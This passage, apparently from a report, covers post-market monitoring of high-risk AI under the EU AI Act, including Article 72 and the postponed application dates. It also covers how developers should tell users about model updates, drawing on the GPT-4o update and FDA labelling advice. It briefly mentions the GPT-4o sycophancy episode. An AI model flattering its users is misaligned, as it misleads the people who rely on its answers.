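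The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Under Article 72, *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies. The amended text of *Chapter IX* makes the monitoring plan part of the system's technical documentation and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template.

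Most of this isn't yet in effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

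The timeline has no separate date for Article 72, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so its duties will probably matter in practice from the dates set for those systems.

### Telling users what changed

People who have learned when to trust a model need to know when that knowledge is out of date. The visa holders in the earlier example need to know that answers about their type of visa have become much less accurate and that they should check them elsewhere. A notice saying only that average accuracy had risen would mislead them. Ideally, the developer would hold back the release until it had fixed the problem.

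A useful notice gives the date and version of the change, the kinds of request it affects, any known new errors, and a way to report others. It should also identify earlier answers that people may need to recheck, because the original fault may have misled them.

OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. For medical devices, the FDA recommends that labelling describe the manufacturer's changes, the data behind them and the device's current performance. It also suggests considering whether users should be able to read the new labelling before an update, or to decline the update.

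In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user on OpenAI's forum asked for a simple change log and a way to postpone or refuse updates. Keeping the old model available for a limited time would let people check their own important cases. But anyone who stays on it keeps the original error, so the developer should explain that error and say when it will withdraw the old model.
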